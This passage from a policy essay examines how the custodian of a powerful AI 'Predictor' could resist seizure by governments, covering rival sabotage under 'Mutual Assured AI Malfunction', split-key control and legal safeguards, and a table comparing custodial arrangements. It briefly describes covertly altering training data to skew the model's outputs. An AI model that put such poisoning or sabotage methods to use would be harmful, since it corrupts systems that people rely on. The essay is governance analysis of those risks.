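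Bengio has spoken to at least a dozen governments in a year and thinks their biggest mistake is treating future AI as a slightly better version of today's. His coalition needs governments to correct that mistake, but a government that did would also have a much stronger motive to take the Predictor for itself, especially if no treaty existed yet.

### Sabotage by rivals

If a government took over a Predictor, rival states might interfere with its use. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate others through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

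A rival state could start by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage a training run, launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat alone may deter states from racing for a monopoly. They want governments to make clear what would provoke each step and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

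States have attacked nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Neither attack ended the programme it targeted, and Iraq started a larger, secret one after losing Osirak. An attack on a Predictor could be harder to notice. Someone who altered its training data slightly might make some of its probabilities wrong, and the custodian might take years to find out.

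The threat is less reliable than nuclear deterrence, because a state may not know how far along its rival is, which building matters or whether a backup exists. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would also risk war. Bombing one in Montreal would carry less risk, although Canada's NATO allies have promised to defend it. Bengio's coalition might therefore attract attacks that its members could not deter alone, particularly if China believed the coalition was seeking a monopoly. Letting Chinese inspectors in could ease that fear, but it would also show them where the computers are.

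### What would it cost a government to override the safeguards?

Defenders of a custodian cannot make a takeover impossible, but they can make it expensive enough that a government might prefer to negotiate.

If several states share custody of the AI, one government has to coerce the others to get its way. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after it admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost about 22 percent of its budget and cut its programmes, but kept Palestine as a member. The United States lost its vote there two years later, a minor loss for a great power. US sanctions on the International Criminal Court have badly hurt individual judges and have so far brought no concrete retaliation from the EU.

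Publicity can make a government lose votes, allies and skilled staff. The atomic scientists' petition to Truman failed while the project was still secret. Months later, after the war, they took their case to the public and helped defeat the bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon drew briefs from retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon still did not back down, and it cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust the company.

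Legal limits agreed in advance delay a government and expose it to the risk of losing in court. Anthropic won in California after waiting exactly six months, then lost a month later under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". The Washington court also excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures the law required before a designation. A charter could forbid the custodian to release the weights while a case is pending, but this would not stop soldiers or police who already had the computers.

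Splitting control by technical means can still work after a government seizes the system. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, nearly 2,000 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine might have been able to replace the controls with enough time and money, but it gave up the warheads in return for compensation and security assurances. The last left in 1996. A government that seized an encrypted Predictor would likewise need the other key-holders to unlock it, unless it took the computers while the model was running unencrypted.

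The cost of building a substitute limits the protection a split key can give. If a government could train its own Predictor for $2 billion, it would not pay more than that to defeat the split key, unless it was in a hurry. If the computing needed to train it kept halving every eight months, and computing were the main cost, the substitute would cost $250 million two years later. Split control therefore protects the custodian best while its lead is new, when a government also has the most to gain from taking the weights.

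### The four arrangements compared

The table gives estimated ratings of how well each arrangement would protect the custodian's independence, mainly from its host state or a great power. Several of the cases involve organizations that only resemble a Predictor's custodian.

| Arrangement | Funding and contracts | Regulation and licences | Legal compulsion | Seizure or theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
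| Nonprofit | Weak without reserves. Columbia settled, while Harvard could afford to sue. | Partial. In 2025 a judge blocked an order that would have stopped Harvard enrolling foreign students. | Partial. The FBI withdrew its demand to the Internet Archive, but a court might insist on a more important one. | Weak (judgement). A nonprofit has no guards to match a state's. |
| National laboratory | Weak. Congress refused much of the money requested for the Genesis Mission. | Weak. Oppenheimer lost his clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb. | Weak. Truman ordered work on that bomb against his scientific advisers' recommendation. | Weak against its own government, which moved Venado to a classified network. Better against outsiders, though Fuchs passed on secrets from Los Alamos. |
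| Several states | Partial. UNESCO survived the loss of American money. | Weak against a great power. American sanctions reached the International Criminal Court's judges in The Hague. | Strong where immunity applies. American courts dismissed the Haiti cholera lawsuit against the UN. | Partial if different states hold the weights and the key. Ukraine had warheads but no launch codes. |
| Licensed company | Partial. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost its Pentagon work. | Weak. One letter took Fable 5 offline for 18 days. | Partial. Apple held out until the FBI found another way into the phone. | Weak (judgement). A court could return the computers, as it returned the steel mills, but could not undo a copy. |
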